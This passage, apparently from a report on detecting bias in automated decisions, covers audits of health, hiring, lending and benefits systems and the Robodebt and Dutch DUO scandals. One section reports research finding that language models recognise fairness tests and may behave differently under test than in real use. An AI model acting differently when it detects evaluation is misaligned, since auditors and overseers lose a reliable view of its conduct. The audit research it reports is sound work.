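The French Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, reached the same conclusion in October 2025 and gave Meta three months to act, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). In both countries, a complaint exposed a systematic error without any job-seeker having to notice it, because an outside organisation had already made the comparison.

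### A health score that predicted costs

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, used records instead of test cases to study software that gave each patient a risk score. US health systems used the software to choose patients for programmes offering extra help with complex illnesses. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, a score in the 97th percentile or above put a patient forward automatically, and a score between the 55th and 96th percentiles left the decision to the patient's doctor.

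Among patients with the same score, around the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those the software put forward. To estimate the effect of an unbiased cut-off, the researchers replaced the healthier white patients above the software's cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. NIHCM, a US health research foundation, summarises this procedure, which raised the share of Black patients to 46.5 per cent.

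The software predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking the accuracy of its cost predictions would not have revealed a problem. But US health systems spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients with the same number of chronic conditions, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score.

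None of these patients had received a refusal. Their doctors might have noticed that one patient needed more help, but could not have seen the pattern without comparing scores and illnesses across thousands of people. Hospitals and insurers had the data to do this. The researchers took their results to the software's maker, which confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients. Together they developed a version that predicted health as well as costs, which cut the bias by 86 per cent on one measure. Chicago Booth notes that other tools of the same type typically predicted costs, so correcting one product would not have corrected the rest.

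### Hiring tools

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) audits hiring software from the company pymetrics, using the company's records of about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The software scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. It did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications, and employers usually rejected these without a person looking at them.

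US regulators treat a hiring process as suspect if it selects one group at less than four fifths of the rate of the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all jobs, the pymetrics tool recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, so it passes, as the company's own researchers had found. But people apply for particular jobs, and when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 82 of the 772 with enough data (10.6 per cent) showed adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

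A lower selection rate does not prove that a test is wrong, because the test might predict job performance. The audit did not examine whether the games predict it, but it does show where an employer should look, which no rejected applicant could have worked out.

One supplier's errors can also affect a person's applications to several employers. Pymetrics reused an applicant's results from most of the games for 330 days, and in some cases different companies used the same model. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were not recommended for any of them, more than independent decisions would produce. By contrast, an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies showed no such excess. To someone rejected by ten companies, it looks as if each company reached the same judgement separately, and they would not think to complain to the supplier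 that scored all ten applications.

Newer tools use general-purpose language models to read résumés, and auditors can test these cheaply by changing the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models on more than 24,000 paired job postings each. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap. An earlier audit may therefore no longer apply once an employer updates its model.

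Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a difference that survived correction for multiple testing. They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study, but only in hiring. The largest effect they found came from the order of the list. The first candidate gained about 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to any demographic difference they measured. Candidates listed lower have no way of knowing that this systematic error hurt them, and tests that compare demographic groups would not find it.

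### Lending tools

Lending audits have produced mixed results. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) used internal data on about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online lender. The lender's model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Loans to men and to Black borrowers earned lower profits, which suggests that these groups got relatively favourable prices.

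Complaints would not have revealed this, because a woman who paid too much saw only her own rate and people who pay too little do not complain. The result covers only one lender's borrowers, so it does not show whether the model wrongly refused other applicants. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) summarises two 2022 studies of US mortgages that offer contrary evidence. One found that replacing a traditional credit model with a machine-learning model widened the differences between racial and ethnic groups. The other found that algorithmic lenders still charged Latino and Black borrowers more, though the gap was smaller than at traditional lenders.

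### Why open records matter

Human decision-makers are also hard to audit. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager accused of bias may lie about why they preferred one candidate, or may not know. Anyone with access to a program can rerun its decision with a different name on the application as often as they like, which is impossible with a manager.

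An investigator can look for the cause of a gap between groups in the outcome that the designers told the program to predict, the data they gave it, and the rule it learned. The gap may also reflect a real difference between the groups that arose before the decision. In the health case, the cause was the choice of outcome, which the designers could have looked up in their own specification. Bommasani and colleagues also relied on a developer's access to its own system when they had pymetrics run 495 models on 939 past applicants, including models for jobs the applicants had never sought. They found that at least 52 of the models would have recommended each applicant.

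The argument holds only if rules require companies to store the program, its training data and the records of how they built it, and to open them to examination. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such rules, detecting discrimination could become even harder than it is now. They also point out that a program sometimes needs information on race to correct for biased data. Coots and colleagues similarly found that adding race and gender to the lender's model would have corrected its errors. Lenders leave those details out because of fair-lending law.

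Language models fit the argument less well. A general-purpose model that ranks résumés has no hiring target for an investigator to look up, and its training data are too large to search for the cause of one gap. Investigators can still change an input and watch the output, but Vohra and Ravikiran found this method sensitive to the design of the test.

### What a notice can repair

A notice tells people that a decision has been made about them and, sometimes, why. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an *adverse action notice*. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons, such as too little income or too many recent loan applications. If the refusal is based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy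 of the report and dispute mistakes in it.

Such a notice lets a person learn of the decision, and it can expose a false fact. An applicant who reads "late payments" and has never paid late knows that something is wrong. A notice could also have helped the Finnish applicant, whose lender at first refused to give any reasons, because an honest lender would have listed his sex and mother tongue.

Reasons are less useful when the fault lies in how the system treats other people. A lender may accurately tell a woman that her income is too low even if it accepts men with the same income. For the patients in the health study, the reason would have been low expected costs, which was true and would have sounded like good news. People who never saw an advert receive no notice at all, because they never applied.

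The evidence on whether notices lead people to spot errors is mostly indirect. In a study for Congress published in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people review their credit reports with a helper. About a quarter found a mistake that might affect their credit score, and about a fifth got a report changed after disputing it. People can therefore find errors in facts about themselves, but these participants had the full reports and help, while a refused applicant has a short letter and must request the report. The study also did not test whether anyone could detect a fault in a lender's scoring rule.

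Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a company or authority bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. On request, the organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Like the right to complain in Article 85, this right has applied since 2 August 2026.

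The right may not help many people yet. People have to ask for an explanation, so they must first know that a high-risk system was involved. The Act requires organisations to tell them, but that duty now starts on 2 December 2027. An organisation might even argue that the right has no effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply. Like the American notice, an explanation of one person's decision also lacks any comparison with other people's decisions.

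### What audits miss

Auditors need access, and the organisation they audit often controls it. Meta chose and pays Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent, to check its compliance with the housing settlement. Guidehouse works from totals that Meta supplies. Imana and colleagues note that it has no access to Meta's internal data and runs no test adverts. Bommasani and colleagues' contract barred pymetrics from vetoing their findings, but they had to sign confidentiality agreements, and their access ended in December 2025.

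Testing from outside needs no permission and costs less. Imana and colleagues spent at most $20 on each advert. But a system may treat a test differently from a real case. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models identical applications under different names, the models ranked them all equally. When the models were then asked what the request had been for, 89 per cent of their answers described a test of fairness or bias, compared with 2 per cent for disguised tests, in which the applications also differed in quality. The models may have ranked the applications equally simply because they were identical, but an auditor who tests only with identical applications learns little about how the model treats real applicants.

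Auditors also find only what they choose to compare. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviews 62 audits of public algorithms and calls for more work on prices tailored to individuals and on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Missing data further limit what auditors can compare. About 60 per cent of the pymetrics applicants had not stated their race, and Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated it. They expect their figures to understate the problem.

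Auditors would not think to look for some errors. Suppose applicants play a game meant to measure how quickly they think, but their scores also depend on how quickly they can click. An applicant with a stiff hand would notice this within a minute, but an auditor comparing scores by race and gender would miss it unless someone had suggested looking at disability and the records included it.

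## User audits: what people find when they compare experiences

An applicant whose stiff hand lowers her score in a hiring game can tell other applicants, some of whom may have had the same trouble. By comparing results, they can check their own case against another, which a single complainant can't do. When they then test the system together, drawing on their experience of it, they are carrying out a *user audit*.

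Researchers also call the practice everyday algorithm auditing. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, define it as the ways in which everyday users detect, understand or question problematic behaviour by a machine through their day-to-day use of it. They collected 15 cases, from search engines to credit cards, and studied four of them closely. A typical audit has four stages, though many stop early:

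1. Someone stumbles on an odd result during ordinary use.
2. They tell others, usually online.
3. People propose explanations and test them on the system.
4. The company changes the system, or the press, the courts or the users themselves respond in some other way.

### Why users notice what auditors miss

One product team spent months removing gender and racial bias from software that describes images, but learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". A Persian speaker noticed that Google Translate turned condolences into congratulations when the message was addressed to people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. To find this error, an auditor would need to know the language and have some reason to try that sentence. Shen and colleagues add that some faults appear only when people use a system in ways its makers did not foresee.

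Some faults are clear from a single instance, as when Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends "gorillas". Others appear only in a comparison. When the researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name and saw adverts about arrest records, she had to search for many other names to find out whether Google showed such adverts more often for names that sound Black.

People nearly always need to compare experiences to find errors in refusals of loans, jobs and benefits. These decisions are also much harder to test repeatedly than a translation program, which a user can give a hundred sentences in an afternoon.

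### Twitter's image cropping

In September 2020 a Twitter user posted pictures of a video call to show that Zoom was failing to recognise a colleague with darker skin. Twitter automatically cropped the wide picture for its preview, which showed only the user, who was white. He swapped the two sides of the picture and got the same result. Another person put the US senator Mitch McConnell at one end of a long image and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that his red tie might be the cause, but the preview still showed McConnell after users swapped the ties. Others varied the background and contrast, or tried cartoon characters and dogs.

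Twitter's image-cropping software predicted where people would look first in a picture and centred the crop on the point with the highest score. Twitter had tested it for bias before using it. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff had combined two faces in one image 200 times for each pair of demographic groups and found no racial or gender bias.

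After the protests, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, repeated the test for the company with 10,000 random pairs of celebrity photographs for each comparison. If the software had treated both groups alike, it would have chosen each about 50 per cent of the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the differences:

| Comparison | Group chosen more often | Share of pairs |
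|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

The users were therefore right that the software favoured white faces, but the effect was much smaller than the most widely shared examples suggested. It was also too small for the company's first test to detect reliably. If the software chose the white face 54 per cent of the time, a test with 200 pairs would have had only about a one in five chance of finding a significant difference.

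Users were wrong about other things. Some had posted examples of the software choosing men over women, but measurements showed that it favored women. Others said that it cropped pictures of women to their bodies. Yee and colleagues checked 100 pictures of each sex and found at most three in each group where the crop missed the head, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. That sample is too small to rule out a rare fault, but it does not support the users' claim.

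The racial result also depended on the set-up. When the researchers scored each photograph separately instead of joining two together, the software favoured Black men rather than white men. It had also favoured Black faces in a Twitter user's experiment, which was more careful than most and used 92 pairs of faces on a white background. Yee and colleagues suspect that the software responded to contrast, so that lighter skin stood out against the dark backgrounds of most celebrity photographs, but they call this speculative.

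Twitter concluded that people should decide for themselves how to crop a picture, instead of adjusting the software to make the percentages equal. By May 2021 its apps showed photographs of standard proportions in full. The process took about eight months, compared with more than two and a half years for the Finnish loan applicant. Anyone with an account could repeat the test for free and see both the original picture and the result.

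The company then offered rewards for finding further biases in the same software. In August 2021, *Twitter's racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find* (Collier, 2021) reported that the software had also learned to ignore people with white or grey hair, people in headscarves and wheelchair users. The company's original test had not included any of these groups.

### Credit limits on the Apple Card

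In November 2019 a tech entrepreneur named Hansson wrote on Twitter that his new Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. An Apple co-founder reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, reviewed both couples' accounts and within days raised the wives' limits to match their husbands'.

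The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a statistical analysis of nearly 400,000 applications from New York. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had received similar results, and the regulator found no unlawful discrimination. It also asked the bank to explain its decision about each person who had complained to the regulator. Each time, the bank could name lawful factors such as income, debt or missed payments.

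Many of the complainants believed that spouses who share their finances are entitled to the same credit. But the bank assessed each spouse's credit file separately, and the files usually differed. Only one spouse might be named on the mortgage, for example, or one might have several credit cards and the other only one. The couples had noticed a real difference, but they were judging it by their household finances, and the law allows a lender to assess borrowers individually.

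The regulator did criticize how the bank treated its customers. US federal law requires a lender to explain a refusal but not a low limit, so it did not entitle Hansson's wife to an explanation. A customer service agent could not explain the difference between the couple's limits either, and the bank made new customers wait six months before they could ask for a higher limit. The regulator thought better explanations could have prevented some of the confusion. The bank dropped the waiting period, and Apple's website now lists the kinds of information the bank uses.

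The complaints thus showed that decisions were badly explained, but they were weak evidence of discrimination. The regulator points out a limit to the finding on discrimination. Lawful factors such as credit history reflect past discrimination, and comparing women and men with equivalent credit histories does not capture that effect.

The people who complained were also an unusual group. Almost all of them told the regulator that earlier applications had gone well, so the Apple Card decision surprised them. User audits start when a decision surprises someone, and people whom lenders have refused for years have much less reason to be surprised by another refusal, even a wrongful one.

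The card later had a different problem with complaints. In 2024 the CFPB's investigators found that Apple had failed to send Goldman Sachs tens of thousands of customers' disputes, according to *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*.

### Attention and evidence

The attention an audit attracts may not match the strength of its evidence. From about 2011, small businesses on the review site Yelp suspected that it hid their good reviews if they refused to buy adverts. They met on Yelp's own forums, compared what had happened to their reviews after calls from its sales staff, and generated years of publicity. Shen and colleagues count almost 700 lawsuits, although the title of an article they cite refers to nearly 700 complaints to the FTC. The lawsuits failed for lack of evidence.

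Guests on Booking.com had much stronger evidence. Some gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question, and the site calculated an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could repeat this, and it proved that the scale did not go down to zero. But guests could not talk to each other on the site and could only mention the problem in their reviews, so hardly anyone else heard of it. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1.

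Two complaints about the same software can get different amounts of attention. In January 2019, a Twitter user pointed out that a preview had cut off the heads of two women and kept those of two men, but few people joined in. The people who started this audit and the later one about race had similar numbers of followers, and Shen and colleagues cannot say why only the race audit spread. They suggest two possible reasons, neither related to how serious the fault was. The Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 may have made people more alert to racism, and the race tests may have been easier to copy and vary.

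The 15 cases have the same weakness. Shen and colleagues began with prominent cases they already knew and then searched news and social media for more, so audits that nobody reported could not be included. The cases show what user audits can do but not how often they succeed.

### Checks on Dutch student grants

Students accused of grant fraud in the Netherlands could not test the system that had selected them, and each knew only about their own accusation. Lawyers and journalists compared their cases for them.

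Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a grant that is about 2,000 euros a year larger. Between 2012 and 2023 the Education Executive Agency (DUO), which pays the grants, looked for students who falsely claimed to have moved out. A simple algorithm gave each student a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Staff then chose whom to investigate, and inspectors visited the student's address or questioned the neighbours.

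One accused student saw that DUO, the Dutch student finance body, had sent the same email to 29 others, most of whom had an ethnic minority background, according to Dutch News' *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023). Two lawyers told DUO in 2020 and 2021 that they suspected ethnic profiling. Another student made an official complaint in 2021, alleging that inspectors had told his aunt they often saw fraud among people of their background. Yet in June 2023 DUO said it had never received any such warning, according to Hofland's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling*.

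That month a group of Dutch news organisations published a survey of lawyers. Of the 70 lawyers they approached, 32 supplied information on 376 court cases over alleged fraud. In 367 of these cases (97.6 per cent), the student had a migration background. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023) also reports that DUO lost one in four court cases.

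The 97.6 per cent means little without the share of all students who have a migration background, which DUO did not record. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, later supplied totals for comparison. According to Ad Valvas' *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, it found that the algorithm labelled students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch descent. It also found that staff selected them for home visits 6.2 times as often as the rest. Even among students with low risk scores, those with a non-European migration background were 1.8 times as likely to be selected for a visit.

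These official figures confirm the bias, but they also suggest that the court cases exaggerated it. Estimates in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) imply that about 19 per cent of the students scored in 2014 had a non-European background. If inspectors visited them 6.2 times as often as the others, they would have made up about 60 per cent of the students visited. Several things could explain the higher share in the court cases. The lawyers may have counted European backgrounds as well, more than half of those approached did not supply information, and in later years the grant went only to vocational students, who more often have a migration background. Students with a migration background may also have been more likely to go to court.

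The disparity did not depend on data about students' origin. Students from Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch families who leave home tend to live closer to their parents, which raised their scores. Staff also excluded people in student houses, most of whom have no migration background. *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a report by the accountancy firm PwC for the education ministry, describes both effects.

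PwC also examined what students had complained about. DUO accepted objections only on paper and did not digitise them, so staff had to read the files by hand to look for patterns. When they did this in 2023, they found only two cases in eleven years that mentioned profiling or how DUO selected students. Most students had presumably argued that they really did live at the address, since that was how to get the money back. Reading the complaints for their content would have missed the pattern, which was in who was complaining. The statistical test for overrepresentation looks for this kind of pattern.

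The success rate of objections and appeals would also have been a poor guide to the bias. In July 2023 the minister confirmed to parliament that most of DUO's decisions survived these challenges (Tweede Kamer, 2023). PwC found a bias in who was selected for home visits, but it did not find that students from neighbourhoods with many migrants were disproportionately likely to lose their grants afterwards. Courts decided whether a student had lived at an address and did not rule on why DUO had chosen to check that student. And 69 per cent of the students selected for further investigation had done nothing wrong, so they had no decision to appeal.

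DUO needed complaints to detect the problem less than this history suggests. PwC found documents showing that DUO officials knew as early as February 2010, while designing the checks, that the selection mostly picked vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. They did not change the criteria. Thirteen years later the journalists' survey made the problem public, and the minister limited DUO to random checks.

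Holstege and colleagues have since shown that DUO could have found the affected group without knowing anyone's origin. Their software divides students into clusters whose rates of high-risk labels differ as much as possible. In the 2014 data it found one cluster, containing a sixth of the students, where the algorithm had labelled half as high risk. An estimated 41 per cent of the students in this cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10 per cent in the cluster with the fewest high-risk labels. Someone would still have had to work out who was in the first cluster.

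The government apologised in March 2024 and later began repaying the fines and reclaimed grants of about 10,000 students. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports that in 2026 the government accepted liability and offered those students a further 2,000 euros each. Another 12,000 students, whom inspectors had visited without financial consequences, can receive 500 euros. They had been selected in the same way, but the court cases did not include them.

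### Experiments with user audits

Researchers have also recruited people to audit systems, which shows how users search for faults when they are not reacting to a viral post. *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) used think-aloud interviews, diaries and workshops. Participants' own experiences of social bias strongly influenced what they looked for and how they interpreted what they found. Auditors with similar lives will therefore probably overlook similar things. Group discussion also helped participants make sense of the results.

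Testing a large system takes more examples than one person can judge. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built a tool that needs only a small number of labels from each participant. The participant labels some online comments as toxic or not, and the tool predicts how that person would label thousands more, using the labels of other people with similar judgements. It shows where these predictions disagree with the software being tested. Seventeen people without technical training used it to audit a widely used model that detects toxic comments. They found faults that experts had already reported and some that had received little attention, such as the model missing veiled hate speech and flagging slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed.

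The experiment shows that non-experts can find faults in a system when they are able to judge its output. With 17 participants, it cannot show what share of the faults non-experts would find, or how many of the people harmed by the model would take part.

More recent work deals with generative AI, which produces text or images on request. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a system in which people compare a model's outputs side by side, see what others have found, and report, discuss and verify possible harms. Its designers tested it in a three-week study with users and interviewed people who develop generative AI in industry. The results are mainly recommendations for designing such tools. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) is about how people and AI could share the work of auditing generative systems.

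Generative AI suits user audits well because anyone can request another output and judge it immediately. Auditing loan or benefit decisions would require different material, because a stranger sees only a refusal. An ombudsman could give volunteers anonymised files and the decisions, and ask them to identify applicants whom the system treated differently for no apparent reason. The volunteers would need to know enough about lending to recognise when there was a good reason for the difference.

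## Official inquiries: dismissed complaints in Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and MiDAS

Officials at the Dutch student finance body knew whom their checks were singling out more than a decade before journalists made it public. Three larger scandals over state benefits, in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan, show in more detail how institutions can handle warnings. In each, agencies accused large numbers of people of receiving money they were not entitled to, and kept doing so while many of the accused protested. Courts, auditors and public inquiries later examined the files, so there is a record of who received the complaints and what they did with them.

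### Robodebt: how averaging creates a debt

Australia adjusts benefits to what a recipient earns in each fortnight, but employers report each worker's pay to the tax office as a total, often for a whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, compared these totals with the earnings recipients had declared, going back to 2010. It wrote to people whose figures differed, telling them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the department divided the total evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as their earnings. The scheme became known as Robodebt.

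Suppose, in a simplified version of the rules, that a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses their job and claims the benefit from January to June, truthfully declaring no income.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit paid | not claimed | $500 |
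| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due after averaging | not claimed | $50 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to $5,850, or $6,435 with the scheme's 10 per cent penalty, though the person owes nothing. If the letter asks them to confirm that they earned $26,000 that year and they truthfully say yes, their answer triggers the debt.

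Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. If the same person claims all year and earns nothing and $600 in alternate fortnights, the correct reduction is $250 every two fortnights. Averaging treats them as earning $300 every fortnight, which gives a reduction of only $200 over the same period. The worst errors against recipients arose when people worked for part of a year and claimed for another part, as many people on unemployment benefit do.

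The department had made such comparisons for years, but on a much smaller scale. Each year its staff picked about 20,000 of roughly 300,000 discrepancies, checked the file and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, reports that the department planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17 and left recipients to find the evidence, sometimes from six or seven years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

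The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later examined how this happened. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of the people the online system had processed. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the inquiry, gives similar figures and puts the number of people with unlawful debts at about 433,000.

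### What the people with debts complained about

In late 2014, before the first Robodebt letters went out, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) states that the Department of Human Services also compared debts calculated by averaging with the amounts staff worked out by hand that year, and just over 95 per cent differed. Officials then removed any mention of averaging from the proposal that went to cabinet.

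Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her supervisor and a help desk in early 2016, and in January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. Public complaints grew quickly after the full online system started in September 2016. That December, the Australian Council of Social Service, the main body for welfare charities, wrote to the minister that averaging was producing wrong debts.

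The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, received 241 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and January 2017. The department sent debt notices to 126,571 people under the online system in 2016, so there were roughly two complaints for every 1,000 people notified. The periods only partly overlap, and some of those notified did owe money. Even so, the rate is close to those Raval found among victims of small frauds, although many of these debts ran to thousands of dollars.

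Glenn, who was acting Ombudsman at the time, describes several of the complaints in detail. In six of them staff recalculated the debt from payslips or other evidence:

| Complainant | Debt demanded | Debt after recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ms H | $5,875 | $0 |
| Ms C | $4,386 | $508 |
| Mr S | $3,777 | $0 |
| Ms G | $2,914 | $610 |
| Ms D | $2,203 | $332 |
| Ms B | $1,442 | $268 |

The total debt fell by 92 per cent. That figure covers only people who complained, but it was a strong reason to check a random sample of all the debts. Glenn suggested testing "a sizeable sample" and noted that the department had never modelled how many debts were too high or too low.

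Several complainants had also worked out what was wrong. Ms D, Mr S, Ms C and Ms M all told the Ombudsman that Centrelink had averaged their income. Unlike the Finnish loan applicant's complaint, theirs named the faulty step in the calculation. Centrelink could have checked Ms H's complaint without any calculation, because her file still held a note that it had contacted her employer in December 2010 and confirmed that she had left the job.

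### How the department counted and read them

The department told the Ombudsman that complaints amounted to less than 1 per cent of the letters it had sent. Glenn suspected that the department was not recording many of them. It had no record of a formal complaint from Ms D. Ms C emailed a minister that she had lost her job through stress and was having suicidal thoughts, but apparently nobody treated this as a complaint. When staff reduced a disputed debt, the department could count that as a reassessment, which did not appear in the complaint figures.

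The department did analyse the complaints it had recorded. In January 2017 it found that people did not understand the first letter, did not know what to do next and were calling the wrong unit. It put a helpline number in the letters, began sending them by registered post, extended the deadline from 21 to 28 days and stopped adding the penalty automatically for people who responded. Complaints helped to bring about these improvements. But the department had sorted the complaints by what people found difficult about using the system, so its analysis could not show that someone who used the system perfectly might still be unable to prove their income from years earlier.

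Public criticism had a similar weakness. About 80 per cent of the initial letters ended in a debt, and critics described the 20 per cent that did not as the error rate. Glenn reasonably rejected this, because a letter asking someone to explain a discrepancy is not in itself a mistake. The department's 2014 test had shown that the errors were among the 80 per cent that ended in a debt.

Meanwhile, ministers and officials publicly insisted that the way the department assessed income had not changed. The minister for human services used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the commission called an abuse of power, according to the Attorney-General's Department. This gave people with wrong debts a good reason not to complain publicly. By July 2017 the minister knew that two families had each linked a relative's suicide to the scheme, but ordered no comprehensive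 review.

### The Ombudsman's investigation

In early 2017 the Ombudsman investigated the scheme, including whether it complied with the law. Officials from both departments met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January, and those from Social Services did not mention the 2014 legal advice. Social Services then obtained a new opinion from one of the lawyers who had written that advice. The opinion said averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", but cited no legislation or case law. When the Ombudsman's office asked for the department's legal advice in February, Social Services sent the new opinion but not the 2014 advice.

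The Ombudsman's staff found out about the problem anyway, because the Department of Human Services had separately sent them a 2015 briefing that referred to a need for new legislation. On 1 March Social Services handed over the 2014 advice and said the scheme had since changed to meet its lawyers' concerns, which the Royal Commission found to be false. The New Daily (2023) reported that the official who had led the Ombudsman's inquiries told the commission there were other documents questioning the scheme's legality that she had never seen before, and said the Department of Human Services had not taken part in good faith.

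The Ombudsman's April 2017 report concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS", the Department of Human Services. This was literally true, because the debts were calculated correctly from averaged income. Ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. The Ombudsman had been misled, but he had also drafted a passage raising the question of legality and left it out. In 2019 his successor removed a similar section from a follow-up report after the head of the department objected.

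The complaints reached the Ombudsman, the independent body that should have been able to investigate their underlying cause. Yet they left later complainants worse off, because anyone who then said that averaging was unlawful had to argue against the Ombudsman as well as the department.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had deliberately misled the Ombudsman and another had misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It did not seek prosecutions, because key admissions made to it could not be used in a criminal trial. By then the Royal Commission's sealed chapter on these people had become public, as Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reported.

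### Tribunal rulings that nobody had to follow

Some people with a Robodebt won appeals at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal because of how the debt was calculated. On 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman's report came out, the tribunal ruled that averaged income was not enough evidence for a debt. The department did not appeal, yet it carried on averaging everyone else's income. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the commission thought that by not appealing, the department had in effect admitted the tribunal's decision was correct.

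A ruling at the tribunal's first level bound the department only in the individual case. These rulings were also unpublished, so the next claimant's lawyer could not cite them. An appeal would have taken the case to a higher level, where decisions were public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the lack of appeals kept the rulings of Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member who repeatedly found against the method, out of public view. The department complied with each ruling and appealed none, so it could keep using the method despite repeated losses.

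Robodebt's appeal record would have been misleading in a different way from those in Medicare Advantage. A single ruling that a method is unlawful applies to every decision made by that method, but a few successful appeals among hundreds of thousands of debts look like a low error rate. Someone has to read the reasons for a ruling to see how far it applies, and a reversal rate leaves them out.

In 2018 an official at the Department of Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for an opinion, and the firm concluded in a draft that averaging was not permissible. The department paid for the advice but did not have it finalised or act on it. The Department of Human Services had earlier hired PwC to help fix the scheme, but never took delivery of PwC's critical report.

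### What stopped Robodebt

Ms Masterton sued in the Federal Court in February 2019. The government's own lawyers advised that averaging could not establish her debt, and the department recalculated it to nil instead of defending the method, hoping to end the case. Deanna Amato sued in the same court in June. The government settled her case in November and accepted a court declaration that averaged income could not prove a debt. By then the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, had given the same advice. The minister ended debts based solely on averaging on 19 November 2019, and the scheme closed in June 2020.

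The commission put the net cost to the government at about $565 million. The government had promised savings of $4.77 billion in the budget, but the estimated savings were $406 million.

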